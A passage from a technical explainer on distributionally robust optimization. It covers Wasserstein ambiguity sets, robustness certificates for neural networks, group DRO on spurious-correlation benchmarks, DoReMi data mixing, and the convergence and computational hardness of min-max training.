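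Because of the exponent, halving the radius with ten uncertain quantities takes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as many records. A fixed number of points covers a space less well as its dimension grows. Suppose the true distribution is uniform over a ten-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, and the modeler measures distance by the largest coordinate difference. The points within 0.23 of any of 1,000 records fill at most half of the cube. At least half of the probability must therefore move more than 0.23, so the Wasserstein distance between the records and the true distribution exceeds 0.115. In one dimension, it would be about 0.01.

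But a planner with only one problem to solve does not need the set to contain the true distribution. *Local-Discrepancy Ambiguity Sets for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Papagoudis and Boskos, 2026) cites later work that adapts the set to a single problem and gives high-confidence guarantees without requiring the set to contain the true distribution with the same confidence.

The steepness formula shows how this can remove the dimension from the exponent. For a convex loss with a Lipschitz constant of 1, the worst expected loss is the recorded average plus *r*, which exceeds the true average whenever *r* is larger than the sampling error of one average. In the ten-dimensional cube, the loss varies by at most 1, so its standard deviation is at most 0.5. With 1,000 records, a radius of 1.645 × 0.5/√1,000, or about 0.026, is enough for approximately 95% confidence, although the ball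 almost certainly excludes the true distribution.

This calculation assumes that the planner fixed the decision before seeing the data. If the decision depends on the data, the bound must hold for all candidate decisions at once, which requires a larger margin. For a linear loss θᵀ*z*, the error is at most ‖θ‖_* times the distance between the recorded and true means, so a radius equal to that distance covers every θ. The distance shrinks like 1/√*n* in any fixed dimension, provided the variances are finite. A planner who uses one set for many unrelated problems, including some whose losses have steep jumps, cannot rely on this radius.

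In practice, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn advise against the formula's radius even for their own method, because the constants are too cautious. They recommend choosing the radius from the data:

- **Cross-validation.** The planner sets aside part of the records, solves the robust problem on the rest for many radii, and keeps the radius whose decision does best on the part set aside. Repeating this with different parts and averaging the chosen radii gives better results but takes longer.
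- **Bootstrapping.** The planner draws many resamples from the records and picks the smallest radius whose predicted worst-case value exceeded the loss on the left-out records in, say, 90% of the resamples.

In simulations of a ten-asset portfolio, with 200 runs for each sample size, performance on new data improved as the radius grew, up to a point, and then got worse. Portfolios with a radius chosen from the data tended to do better on new data than portfolios optimized on the records alone. Those with a radius chosen by bootstrapping met their performance guarantees noticeably more often than the target required.

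At a very large radius, the best portfolio divides the money equally among all ten assets. The simulated future data always followed the same distribution as the records, so the experiment is evidence only that these methods protect against sampling error. Cross-validation cannot show how far the river might rise if the climate changes.

### A separate budget for each region

Papagoudis and Boskos address a different source of excess caution. With a single transport budget, the adversary can use all of it where it increases the loss most. They therefore divide the outcomes into regions and limit the transport out of each one separately. In the dual problem, each region has its own multiplier.

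Suppose a planner with the records 1, 2 and 6 wants to know how likely a value of 7 or more could be, with a total budget of 0.5. With a single budget, the adversary moves the whole record at 6 to 7, which uses up 1/3, and uses the remaining 1/6 to move a small part of the record at 2 to 7. The worst probability is 36.7%. If the budget is instead split in proportion to the number of records, with 1/3 for moving the records below 4 and 1/6 for moving the record above 4, the worst probability falls to 23.3%.

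The refinement does not always help. For a convex loss with the same steepness *L* everywhere, on an unbounded space, the multiplier on every region's budget must be at least *L*. The worst case is then the average loss plus *L* times the sum of the budgets, the same as with a single budget equal to that sum. Papagoudis and Boskos report that their sets can lead to better decisions than ordinary Wasserstein balls in simulations. They do not yet have a formula for budgets that guarantee a given confidence, so they calibrate the budgets by computation for a chosen class of distributions.

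### Neural networks

The loss of a neural network is not convex in its input, so the steepness formula does not apply. Finding the worst input is NP-hard for networks built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, get around this by fixing the price λ instead of the radius. With squared distance as the moving cost, they minimize the average over the training data of

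$$\phi_\lambda(\theta;z_i)=\max_z\big[\ell(\theta;z)-\lambda\|z-z_i\|^2\big]$$

where θ now stands for the network's weights. The cost of changing a label is infinite, so the adversary can alter only the inputs. Each training step works as follows:

1. Pick a training example at random.
2. Starting from it, take several small steps that raise the penalized loss. The experiments used 15.
3. Compute how the ordinary loss at the altered example changes with each weight, and adjust the weights to lower it.

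The last step can ignore how the altered example would shift as the weights change. That example already maximizes the penalized loss, so a small shift has almost no effect on that loss.

The second step is easy when the penalty curves more sharply than the loss. Suppose the gradient of the loss changes by at most *M* per unit of distance. The penalty λ‖*z* − *z*ᵢ‖² has curvature 2λ, so when λ is above *M*/2, the loss minus the penalty is strictly concave and has a single peak, which gradient steps will find. Sinha and colleagues state the condition as λ ≥ *M* because they allow other moving costs. They use smooth units instead of ReLU units, which have kinks where the gradient jumps, so no such *M* exists for them.

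When the penalty for moving the data is high, the adversary moves it only slightly, so the method guarantees only small to moderate robustness. When the penalty is below the threshold, the method becomes a heuristic like other forms of adversarial training.

### A certificate for any budget

A developer who fixes the penalty λ can still bound the worst expected loss on the data for any root-mean-square radius *r*. The bound is λ*r*² plus the average of φ_λ, because the dual gives an upper bound at every λ.

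The squared loss has *M* = 2. For the records 1, 2 and 6, the decision 2 and λ = 6, the adversary multiplies each record's distance from the decision by λ/(λ − 1) = 1.2, which moves the records to 0.8, 2 and 6.8. The average squared move is 0.227, and the average of φ_λ is 6.8. At a budget of 0.227, the certificate is 6 × 0.227 + 6.8 = 8.16, exactly the average squared loss of the moved records. At a budget of 1, the certificate is 12.8 and the true worst case is 11.4, so the bound still holds but is less tight.

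A bound for new data must also include the sampling error. Sinha and colleagues prove that this error grows with √(*d*/*n*) for a model with *d* weights and *n* training examples, and they concede that the resulting bounds may be too large for security-critical uses. The developer can omit the sampling term by computing the certificate on test examples, but the certificate then covers only alterations of those examples.

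They tested the method on MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits. Their network and those trained with other adversarial methods all classified at least 99% of the unaltered test images correctly. Their method matched or beat the others against small attacks but did worse against large ones. Training took 5 to 10 times as long as ERM, about the same as the other adversarial methods. The certificate depends on finding the worst alteration of each training example, and the search could have missed it for the 2% of examples where the inner problem was not concave. MNIST is also an easy benchmark, so these results are weak evidence of how the method would perform on larger networks.

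### When no point can move further than the radius

Standard adversarial training limits how far each example can move, instead of the average distance. This is the limiting case of a Wasserstein ball. For any power *p* of at least 1, a modeler can limit the moves δᵢ of whole records by

$$\Big(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\delta_i^{\,p}\Big)^{1/p}\le r$$

With *p* = 1 this limits the average move, and with *p* = 2 the root-mean-square move. As *p* grows, the largest move dominates the sum, and the left-hand side approaches the largest δᵢ. In the limit, every record can move by up to *r* but no further, and the adversary no longer has to share a budget among them. The worst expected loss is then

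$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\;\max_{\|z-z_i\|\le r}\ell(\theta;z)$$

This is the objective of adversarial training. For neural networks, developers can only approximate it because the inner maximization usually has many local peaks. The table compares the limits for the records 1, 2 and 6, a decision of 2 and a radius of 0.5.

| What the radius limits | Furthest one whole record can move | Worst average distance loss | Worst average squared loss |
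|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing moves | 0 | 1.67 | 5.67 |
| Average move | 1.5 | 2.17 | Unlimited |
| Root-mean-square move | 0.87 | 2.17 | 8.30 |
| Largest move | 0.5 | 2.17 | 7.58 |

The limits all give the same result for the distance loss because moving every record by 0.5 satisfies each of them. For the squared loss, the adversary does more damage if it can concentrate its budget on the record already furthest from the decision.

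If an attacker moves each example by at most *r*, the root-mean-square move is also at most *r*. A certificate for the root-mean-square limit therefore covers that attacker too, as Sinha and colleagues note for test data. The converse does not hold, because a model that withstands every move of up to 0.5 may still fail if an attacker moves a few examples further and leaves the rest alone, keeping the root-mean-square move within 0.5.

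## Can a model be trained to do well on its worst group?

A developer who already knows which kinds of cases a model may handle badly can define them as groups and guard against changes in their proportions. The groups might be types of photograph, sources of text, or the people who rate a system's answers.

Suppose the training data fall into *m* groups, and let *L*_g(θ) be the average loss on group *g* of a model with weights θ. The ambiguity set contains every mixture of the groups, from equal shares to a population that consists of one group alone. The expected loss under a mixture with shares *q*_g is a weighted average of the group losses, and a weighted average never exceeds its largest entry. Therefore

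$$\max_{q}\sum_{g=1}^m q_g L_g(\theta)=\max_{g}L_g(\theta)$$

The worst mixture of groups is always a single group. For example, with group losses of 0.2, 0.5 and 1.1, an equal mixture of the last two groups has an average loss of 0.8, while the third group alone has a loss of 1.1.

Researchers call training against this set group DRO. Hu and colleagues also let the adversary reweight whole categories, but they used a radius to limit how far the proportions could shift. Group DRO has no radius, so a group with 1% of the data counts as much as one with 90%.

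### Waterbirds on land

A spurious correlation is a link between a feature and the right answer that holds in most of the training data but not in general. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) studied this in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. In their Waterbirds training set, 95% of waterbirds are on water and 95% of landbirds are on land.

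A classifier that looks only at the background therefore gets 95% of the training images right. It misclassifies all 56 waterbirds on land, but they make up just 1.2% of the 4,795 images, so they hardly affect the average. Each of the four combinations of bird and background is a group.

The researchers also used two existing datasets:

- **CelebA** contains photographs of celebrities. The task is to tell blond hair from dark hair, and the spurious feature is gender. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men.
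- **MultiNLI** contains pairs of sentences. The task is to decide whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. The people who wrote the contradictions often used words such as "never" and "nobody", so a model can learn to treat those words as a sign of contradiction. The smallest of the six groups, sentences that follow from the first but contain such a word, has 1,521 of the 206,175 training examples.

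The training algorithm needs to know each example's group, but the finished model does not.

### One training step

The algorithm keeps a weight *q*_g for each group, and all the weights are equal at the start. Each step works as follows:

1. Pick a group at random, with equal probability for each, and draw a training example from it.
2. Compute the model's loss ℓ on the example and multiply the group's weight by exp(ηℓ), where η is a step size.
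3. Divide all the group weights by their sum, so that they add up to 1.
4. Adjust the model to lower the loss on the example, with a step proportional to the group's new weight.

In practice, developers process examples in batches, so one step can update several group weights. Suppose two groups each have a weight of 0.5, their losses are 0.2 and 1.2, and η is 1. The multipliers are exp(0.2) = 1.22 and exp(1.2) = 3.32, which turn the weights into 0.61 and 1.66. Dividing each by their sum gives new weights of 0.27 and 0.73.

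The model now adjusts 2.7 times as strongly to the second group as to the first. If the losses stayed the same, another step would change the group weights to 0.12 and 0.88. Normally the second group's loss falls, and the weights stop changing once the two losses are equal.

An earlier algorithm trained only on the group that currently had the highest average loss, and Sagawa and colleagues found it unstable in some settings. They fixed this by adjusting the weight on each group gradually, which added less than 5% to the running time. Their proof that their algorithm converges covers only convex losses, so it does not apply to neural networks.

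### Why group DRO needs regularization

Regularization is any technique that stops a model from fitting its training data too closely. Sagawa and colleagues compared ERM with group DRO under ordinary regularization and under two stronger kinds. One was a penalty on large network weights, set 10,000 times higher than usual for Waterbirds and 1,000 times higher for CelebA. The other was early stopping, which for Waterbirds meant one pass through the training data instead of 300.

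The table gives accuracy on new examples, in percent. The average weights each group by its share of the training data.

| Regularization | Dataset | Average, ERM | Average, group DRO | Worst group, ERM | Worst group, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Waterbirds | 97.3 | 97.4 | 60.0 | 76.9 |
| Ordinary | CelebA | 94.8 | 94.7 | 41.1 | 41.1 |
| Ordinary | MultiNLI | 82.5 | 82.0 | 65.7 | 66.4 |
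| Strong penalty | Waterbirds | 95.7 | 96.6 | 21.3 | 84.6 |
| Strong penalty | CelebA | 95.8 | 93.5 | 37.8 | 86.7 |
| Early stopping | Waterbirds | 93.8 | 93.2 | 6.7 | 86.0 |
| Early stopping | CelebA | 94.6 | 91.8 | 25.0 | 88.3 |
| Early stopping | MultiNLI | 82.8 | 81.4 | 66.0 | 77.7 |

With ordinary regularization, the networks classified at least 99% of each group's training examples correctly. If the loss is close to zero on every example, it is close to zero for every mixture of groups, so a network that is optimal for ERM is also optimal for group DRO. The group weights can still shift, but they multiply updates that are almost zero.

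The network can memorize the 56 waterbirds on land and still rely on the background for new images. Sagawa and colleagues conclude that group DRO doesn't help when the network can memorize its training data this way. The CelebA and MultiNLI results fit that conclusion, but on Waterbirds group DRO raised worst-group accuracy by 17 points.

A strongly regularized model can't fit every example, and ERM and group DRO differ in which examples they get wrong. ERM does poorly on the small group because that group contributes little to the average loss. On Waterbirds, the strong penalty lowered ERM's worst-group accuracy to 35.7% even on the training images, compared with 97.5% for group DRO.

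ERM does better without the strong penalty, so the fairest comparison uses each method's best settings. Worst-group accuracy then rose from 63.7% to 91.4% on Waterbirds, from 47.8% to 88.9% on CelebA, and from 66.4% to 77.7% on MultiNLI. Average accuracy fell by 3.5, 2.0 and 1.4 points, respectively.

Even with the strong penalty, accuracy on new images was 15.4 points lower than in training for the smallest Waterbirds group and 1.0 point lower for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore also add *C*/√*n*_g to each group's loss, where *n*_g is the group's size and *C* is a constant they tune. With *C* = 2, this adds 0.27 to the loss for the 56 waterbirds on land and about 0.03 to the loss for the roughly 3,500 landbirds on land. The correction raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5% and lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%.

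### Do simpler methods work as well?

An alternative is to give every group the same fixed weight. When Sagawa and colleagues tried this, worst-group accuracy was 88.0% on Waterbirds and 83.3% on CelebA, which is most of the gain from group DRO. On MultiNLI, equal weights overemphasized the rarest group and hurt the others, and worst-group accuracy was 64.8%, slightly below ERM. Group DRO adjusts its weights according to the losses, so it does not depend on the smallest group being the hardest.

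In convex problems, some fixed weighting always gives the same solution as group DRO, although finding it is as hard as solving the robust problem. For neural networks there may be no such weighting. Suppose model A has losses of 0 and 1 on two groups, model B has losses of 1 and 0, and model C has a loss of 0.6 on both. Group DRO picks C. With fixed weights, either A or B always has a weighted loss of at most 0.5, so no weighting picks C. (This simplifies a counterexample from Sagawa and colleagues.)

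Another option is to discard data until all the groups are the same size. This would leave only 224 images in Waterbirds and 5,548 in CelebA. Yet Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, found that balancing classes or groups, by discarding or reweighting data, matched the best existing methods, trained faster and added no settings to tune.

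They concluded that group labels matter more for choosing between trained models than for the training itself. But selection alone is not enough. Sagawa and colleagues also chose their ERM models by worst-group accuracy on held-out data, and those models reached only 63.7% on Waterbirds.

Two other alternatives start from an ordinary ERM model. In last-layer retraining, which Polina Kirichenko and others proposed in 2023, the developer retrains only the network's final layer on a small dataset with groups of equal size. The assumption is that the network has already learned to recognize birds but gives too much weight to backgrounds. In Just Train Twice, the developer trains one model, then trains a second with more weight on the examples the first misclassified. The training data needs no group labels, but developers still commonly tune the method on a validation set that has them.

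Jo, Kim and Chae (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*, report these accuracies in percent, with the average in brackets:

| Method | Group labels for training data | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 62.6 (97.3) | 47.7 (94.9) |
| Just Train Twice | No | 83.8 (89.3) | 81.5 (88.1) |
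| Last-layer retraining | Yes | 90.2 (97.0) | 80.7 (90.6) |
| Group DRO | Yes | 90.6 (92.7) | 89.3 (92.6) |

On Waterbirds, last-layer retraining is the better choice, because it almost matches group DRO on the worst group and its average is four points higher. On CelebA, group DRO is ahead by almost nine points on the worst group.

### Eight images of the smallest group

These benchmarks offer favorable conditions, since even Waterbirds has 56 training images of its smallest group, and its validation images are split evenly between backgrounds. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) tested group DRO in harder conditions, using nine versions of five image datasets. Eight of the versions had only 800 training images, with eight in each minority group.

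Group DRO improved worst-group accuracy in eight of the nine versions, but it was still below 60% in seven. On a version of the CelebA hair-colour task with eight blond men in the training set, group DRO raised worst-group accuracy only from 40.6% to 43.0%. It had higher worst-group accuracy than last-layer retraining in seven versions and a higher average of the four group accuracies in five.

Counterfactual knowledge distillation was the strongest method overall, with the highest average group accuracy in six versions. It alters images until the classifier's prediction changes, then asks a teacher whether the correct label has changed too. If the correct label is the same, it adds the altered image to the training data with its original label.

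Several features of the study favoured this method. The researchers trained its teacher, a second network, on data without the spurious correlation, and the other methods did not use that data. Bender is also one of the method's inventors. Group DRO normally trains a model from the start, but here it had to repair an already biased network. Last-layer retraining had to reuse images that the network had already memorized.

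Each minority group had two validation images, so its validation accuracy could only be 0%, 50% or 100%, and the choice of settings depended largely on luck. This problem affects any method that is tuned using group accuracy.

Group DRO's remaining advantage is therefore narrow. It clearly beats ERM when each group has enough labelled examples for training and tuning, but training on balanced data is a simpler way to get much of the same gain. The case for group DRO is strongest on datasets like MultiNLI, where a group's size is a poor guide to its difficulty.

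### When a group itself changes

Group DRO assumes that only the proportions of the groups change. Jo and colleagues tested what happens when the examples within a group change too. They trained on CelebA with no blond men in glasses, then tested on blond men who all wore glasses. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy fell from 89.3% to 59.8%.

Their remedy lets the adversary choose any mixture of groups and also move each example in a group of size *n*_g by up to ε/√*n*_g, so examples in smaller groups can move farther. The adversary moves the network's internal representation of the image just before the final layer, because distances there reflect an image's content better than distances between pixels. Each training step first shifts the representation in the direction that raises the loss, then updates the group weights and the network as in group DRO.

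This raised worst-group accuracy on the glasses test to 72.1%, still 18 points below the method's result without the change. On the original datasets, it was at most about one point better than group DRO. Because Jo and colleagues chose the changes, the tests show that the method can help with such shifts but not how often they occur. The method also gives no certificate, because the single shift in each step only approximates the worst case.

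### Knowing the groups

The developer has to choose the groups and label the data accordingly, but some imprecision is tolerable. Sagawa and colleagues replaced gender in CelebA with a related attribute, whether the person wears lipstick, and added four irrelevant ones such as smiling, which produced 64 groups. Training with these groups gave a worst-group accuracy of 78.9% on the original four groups, compared with 86.7% when training with the correct groups and 37.8% for ERM.

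Labelling every example's group is often impractical, so several methods infer the groups. Ghosal and Li (*Distributionally Robust Optimization with Probabilistic Group*, 2023) train a small classifier on a few labelled images to estimate the probability that each image belongs to each group. Each image's loss then counts towards several groups in proportion to these probabilities. This suits Waterbirds photographs that show both land and water.

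With group labels only for the validation set, their method reached a worst-group accuracy of 91.0% on Waterbirds and 90.0% on CelebA. Group DRO with full group labels reached 90.7% and 88.7%, but these differences are within the variation between runs. With labels for 5% of the validation images (988 images for CelebA), their method reached 89.2% and 89.4%.

Inferring groups without any labels is harder. Delzer and Bender clustered heat maps of the image regions that influenced the classifier's decisions, then inspected the clusters by hand. They obtained usable groups for only five of the nine versions. In one of those five, the method assigned 30 images to a minority group that really had ten, and only six of the 30 belonged there.

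Noisy records, which can mislead methods that reweight individual examples without group labels, remain a problem even when the group labels are perfect. Suppose annotators gave the wrong answer for 20% of the examples in group A and made no mistakes in group B. If there are two possible answers and the model cannot memorize the errors, its average cross-entropy loss on A cannot fall below

$$-0.8\log 0.8-0.2\log 0.2\approx 0.50$$

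Group A can therefore remain the worst group however well the model learns. Lowering B's loss below 0.50 does not improve the objective. A model has that loss if it gives the right answer a probability of only 61% on every example in B. Group DRO can thus produce a mediocre model for the clean group while concentrating training on errors that no model should learn.

Subtracting each group's lowest achievable loss from its actual loss would remove this distortion, but the developer has to estimate those lowest losses. The method applies Savage's idea of regret to groups. Correcting the labels is safer if it is affordable. Waterbirds has three species of landbird labeled as waterbirds, and Jo and colleagues report that correcting these labels raised group DRO's worst-group accuracy from 90.6% to 94.1%.

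### Choosing the text for a language model

Developers train language models on text from many sources, such as books, Wikipedia and web pages, and must decide how much to use from each. Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023), in *DoReMi*, treat the sources as groups and let group DRO set the proportions:

1. Train a small model with group DRO over the sources.
2. Use the group weights from that training as the proportions for the full dataset.
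3. Sample the dataset again in those proportions and train a much larger model on it.

The small model had 280 million weights and the large one 8 billion. Both were trained on The Pile, a public collection of text from many sources. On tasks where the model is given only a few examples, the large model's average accuracy was 6.5 percentage points higher than that of a baseline trained on the collection's default proportions. It matched the baseline's accuracy after 2.6 times fewer training steps. It also predicted text from every source better than the baseline did, including sources whose share had fallen.

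On another dataset, GLaM, the method performed as well as proportions that developers had tuned directly on the evaluation tasks, even though it had no information about those tasks. This is stronger evidence than the gain on The Pile, because default proportions are easier to beat than tuned ones.

The method does not protect the worst source the way group DRO protects waterbirds on land. The adversary acts only while the small model is training, and the large model then trains on a fixed mixture. As the example with models A, B and C showed, a fixed mixture may not lead a neural network to the robust solution. Xie and colleagues use the worst case to find good proportions with little compute, so the reason to use the method is its measured results, not a guarantee.

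## Does min-max training of neural networks converge?

The proof that group DRO converges covers only convex losses, and most guarantees for min-max training have a similar restriction. Ordinary training works fairly well without convexity because small gradient steps keep lowering the loss until its gradient is nearly zero. In min-max training, one player lowers the loss while the other raises it, so the steps can circle forever or spiral outwards.

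### What convexity provides

A loss *f*(*x*, *y*) is convex-concave if it is convex in the decision *x* and concave in the adversary's choice *y*. John von Neumann proved the minimax theorem for simple games in 1928, and Maurice Sion extended it to convex-concave losses in 1958. By this theorem, the order of moves makes no difference:

$$\min_x\max_y f(x,y)=\max_y\min_x f(x,y)$$

Both players must choose from convex sets, and at least one set must be closed and bounded.

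The warehouse owner's lottery is an example. If the owner chooses probabilities for the options and the adversary chooses a probability of flood, the expected regret is linear in each. The owner's best lottery limits it to 1.5. If the adversary had to move first, it could set the probability of flood to 1/2. The expected regret would then be 1.5 for sandbags or the barrier and 3 for moving the stock, so the owner still could not get below 1.5.

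These two choices form a saddle point, also called a Nash equilibrium, because neither player can gain by changing only their own choice. Simple gradient methods can find one. *On Gradient Descent Ascent for Nonconvex-Concave Minimax Problems* (Lin, Jin and Jordan, 2020) cites results showing that they reach an error of ε in about 1/ε² steps.

Without convexity and concavity, a saddle point may not exist. Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis (2020), in *The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization*, give the example of the loss (*x* − *y*)², which has no saddle point when the decision-maker chooses *x* and the adversary chooses *y*, both between 0 and 1. If the decision-maker moves first, the best choice is 1/2 and the loss is 1/4. If the adversary moves first, the decision-maker copies the adversary's number and the loss is 0. They also prove that deciding whether even an approximate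 saddle point exists is NP-hard in general.

### Spirals on the loss *xy*

The usual algorithm is gradient descent ascent. At each step, *x* moves in the direction that lowers the loss and *y* moves in the direction that raises it. For the loss *xy*, the saddle point is at (0, 0), and simultaneous steps of size *s* give

$$x'=x-sy,\qquad y'=y+sx,\qquad x'^2+y'^2=(1+s^2)(x^2+y^2)$$

With *s* = 0.1, each step multiplies the distance from the saddle point by √1.01, so after 100 steps the distance is about 1.64 times as large. If the players take turns instead, the point moves around an ellipse and never converges to the saddle point.

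The extragradient method first takes a trial step, then returns to the starting point and moves using the gradients at the trial point. Here that gives

$$x'=(1-s^2)x-sy,\qquad y'=(1-s^2)y+sx$$

Each step now multiplies the distance by √0.9901, so after 100 steps it is about 0.61 of its original value. The method converges because each player responds to the other's predicted next position.

Some gradient methods fail to converge on the loss *xy*, even though it is convex-concave. If the step size shrinks over time, the average of the points that simultaneous gradient steps visit does converge, but this result relies on convexity. Neural network losses are generally not convex, and averaging the weights of two good networks can produce a bad one.

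Grimmer, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Limiting Behaviors of Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization via Continuous-Time Systems*, found the same three behaviours in a small generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one model generates fake data and another tries to tell it from real data. They trained single-layer models on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. Simultaneous steps spiralled outwards, alternating steps circled, and extragradient steps converged.

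Penalizing large weights for both players also stopped the spiral. As the penalty grew, simultaneous steps settled into a cycle, which then shrank to a point. On the loss *xy*, adding 0.05*x*² − 0.05*y*² and taking plain gradient steps of size 0.1 gives the same moves as the extragradient method. But in general a penalty also moves the solution.

### Where gradient descent ascent settles

When there is no saddle point, researchers look for local solutions. Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan (2020), in *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?*, distinguish three kinds:

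- **Local Nash equilibrium.** Neither player can gain by making a small change while the other stays put.
- **Local minimax point.** The adversary's choice is a local maximum, and the decision is a local minimum of the loss after the adversary makes its best nearby reply. This must hold however small the adversary's neighbourhood is.
- **Stationary point.** The gradients for both players are zero.

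For a smooth loss without constraints, every local Nash equilibrium is a local minimax point, and every local minimax point is stationary. Jin and colleagues argue that local minimax is the right target for adversarial training, because the attacker moves after the developer chooses the network.

The table shows three losses with a stationary point at the origin. The last two columns give the factor by which each step multiplies the distance from the origin in the long run. A factor above 1 means the steps move away from the origin.

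| Loss | The origin is | *x* and *y* steps both 0.1 | *x* step 0.025, *y* step 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *xy* | A Nash equilibrium | 1.005 | 1.001 |
| −*x*² + 5*xy* − *y*² | Local minimax but not Nash | 1.10 | 0.95 |
| *x*² + 2*xy* + *y*²/2 | Neither | 0.96 | 1.03 |

With equal steps, the algorithm misses the local minimax point of the second loss and wrongly settles at the origin for the third. When *x* = 0, the third loss is *y*²/2, so *y* = 0 is the adversary's least damaging choice. If *y* can range from −1 to 1, the worst-case loss at *x* = 0 is 0.5, but the algorithm ends with a loss of 0, so a developer who watched only the loss would think training had succeeded.

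Giving the adversary larger steps corrects both errors. Jin and colleagues prove that, as the ratio of the adversary's step size to the decision-maker's grows without limit, the algorithm's stable points become exactly the local minimax points. The exceptions are stationary points where the loss has no curvature in some direction of *y*, as in *xy*. However, for any fixed ratio, they construct a loss with a local minimax point where the algorithm does not settle.

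Even a global solution of a min-max problem may not be a stationary point. For the loss 0.2*xy* − cos *y*, with *y* between −2π and 2π, the best decision is *x* = 0, and the adversary's best replies to it are π and −π. At *y* = π, the slope in *x* is about 0.63, so gradient steps move *x* away from the best decision. The adversary would then do better at −π, but small steps in *y* cannot cross the valley between the two peaks.

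### When only the inner problem is concave

Many training problems are nonconvex in the network's weights but concave in the adversary's variables. In group DRO, for example, the adversary chooses the group weights, and the loss is linear in them. Let Φ(*x*) be the worst-case loss of decision *x*, the maximum of *f*(*x*, *y*) over *y*. Lin and colleagues prove that gradient descent ascent with smaller steps for *x* than for *y* finds a point where Φ is nearly flat, provided that *f* is smooth and the adversary's set is convex and bounded.

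If the tolerated slope is ε, the number of gradient computations grows in proportion to 1/ε² when the loss is strongly concave in *y* (its curvature never falls below some positive amount) and 1/ε⁶ when the loss is merely concave. Halving the tolerated slope therefore takes 4 times as much computation in the first case and up to 64 times in the second, or 16 and 256 times when gradients are estimated from random examples. These are upper bounds, so actual training may need less.

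Sinha and colleagues' method makes the inner maximization strongly concave when the penalty for moving the data is large enough. Lin and colleagues list ordinary adversarial training as a problem with a concave inner part, but Jin and colleagues treat it as nonconcave. The second description is more accurate for neural networks, because the inner maximization has many local maxima.

Some results replace concavity with the Polyak-Łojasiewicz (PŁ) condition, under which the squared gradient norm is at least a fixed multiple of the gap between the current objective value and the best one. A player whose problem satisfies this condition cannot get stuck at a point that is only locally best. But *Stochastic Gradient Descent Ascent is Suboptimal for Nonconvex-PŁ Min-Max Games* (2026) shows that stochastic gradient descent ascent is not the most efficient method in that setting.

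### How hard is the general problem?

Daskalakis and colleagues studied approximate solutions called (ε, δ)-local equilibria, in which neither player can improve the loss by ε or more by moving a distance of at most δ. Suppose the loss changes by at most *G* per unit of distance and its gradient by at most *L*. If δ is less than ε/*G*, every point is an equilibrium. If δ is less than √(2ε/*L*), an equilibrium always exists, but it can be hard to find.

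Their hardness theorem applies to algorithms that learn about the loss only by asking for its value and gradient at chosen points. It has these conditions:

- The loss takes values between −1 and 1, and ε is at most *G*²/*L*.
- δ is at least √(ε/*L*) and less than √(2ε/*L*).
- The *d* variables lie between 0 and 1 and satisfy linear constraints, which may link the two players' choices.
- *G*, *L*, 1/ε and 1/δ grow at most polynomially with *d*.

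Under these conditions, there are losses for which every such algorithm needs a number of queries exponential in *d*. For minimization, by contrast, projected gradient descent finds an approximate local minimum with a number of queries proportional to *L*/ε, whatever the number of variables.

In minimization, every improving move lowers the loss, so a sequence of improving moves can never return to its start. When one player minimizes the loss and the other maximizes it, improving moves can form a cycle. For example, let the loss be *xy*, where one player chooses *x* to minimize it, the other chooses *y* to maximize it, and each variable can be 1 or −1. From (1, 1), the players can move to (−1, 1), (−1, −1), (1, −1) and back to (1, 1), and each move helps the player who makes it.

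The problem also appears hard for an algorithm that can read the formula for the loss, because it is PPAD-complete. PPAD is a class of problems that always have a solution, and computing a Nash equilibrium of a general game is a famous example. In the standard problem of the class, the solver is given the start of one path in a huge network of one-way paths and has to find another endpoint. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for it.

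The 2020 theorem relied on linked constraints, so it did not cover adversarial training, where the permitted changes to an image do not depend on the network's weights. *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* (Bernasconi and Castiglioni, 2026) closed this gap by proving that the problem is PPAD-hard even when the only constraint is that each variable lies between 0 and 1. *Min-Max Optimization Requires Exponentially Many Queries* (Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2026) then proved, without any assumption about PPAD, that the number of queries needed can be exponential in this setting too. A solution here only has to be a point where neither player can improve the loss by more than ε to first order, which is a weaker condition than most definitions of a local solution.

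These theorems concern the hardest losses that satisfy the conditions. Bernasconi and colleagues construct theirs by encoding logic circuits in the loss, and nobody has shown that the losses of trained networks resemble them. The theorems rule out a guarantee of fast convergence for every loss that satisfies the conditions, but they don't determine whether a particular training run will converge.

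### Algorithms with guarantees, and their cost

*STay-ON-the-Ridge* (Daskalakis, Golowich and colleagues, 2022) gives an algorithm that always reaches a local equilibrium under some technical conditions on the second derivatives and on behaviour at the boundary. The algorithm starts at a corner of the box of permitted values and deals with one variable at a time. A variable is satisfied if its gradient is zero, or if it is at a limit and its player would only want to push it past that limit. To satisfy the next variable, the algorithm follows a curve along which the earlier ones stay satisfied. If it reaches the boundary of the box, it changes which variables it holds fixed and continues.

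No quantity improves steadily along the path, so the proof relies instead on there being finitely many stages, each with at most one successor and one predecessor. The first stage has no predecessor, so the path can never loop back, and it can end only at a solution. The same argument defines PPAD, and it puts no useful limit on the length of the path. The algorithm also needs second derivatives, and for a network with a million weights, the full matrix of them has 10¹² entries.

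Other methods keep the low cost of gradient steps but assume more about the loss. Pethick, Latafat and colleagues (2023), in *Escaping limit cycles*, let *z* combine *x* and *y*, and let *F*(*z*) be the gradient with the sign reversed for the adversary's part. They assume that some solution *z*\* satisfies

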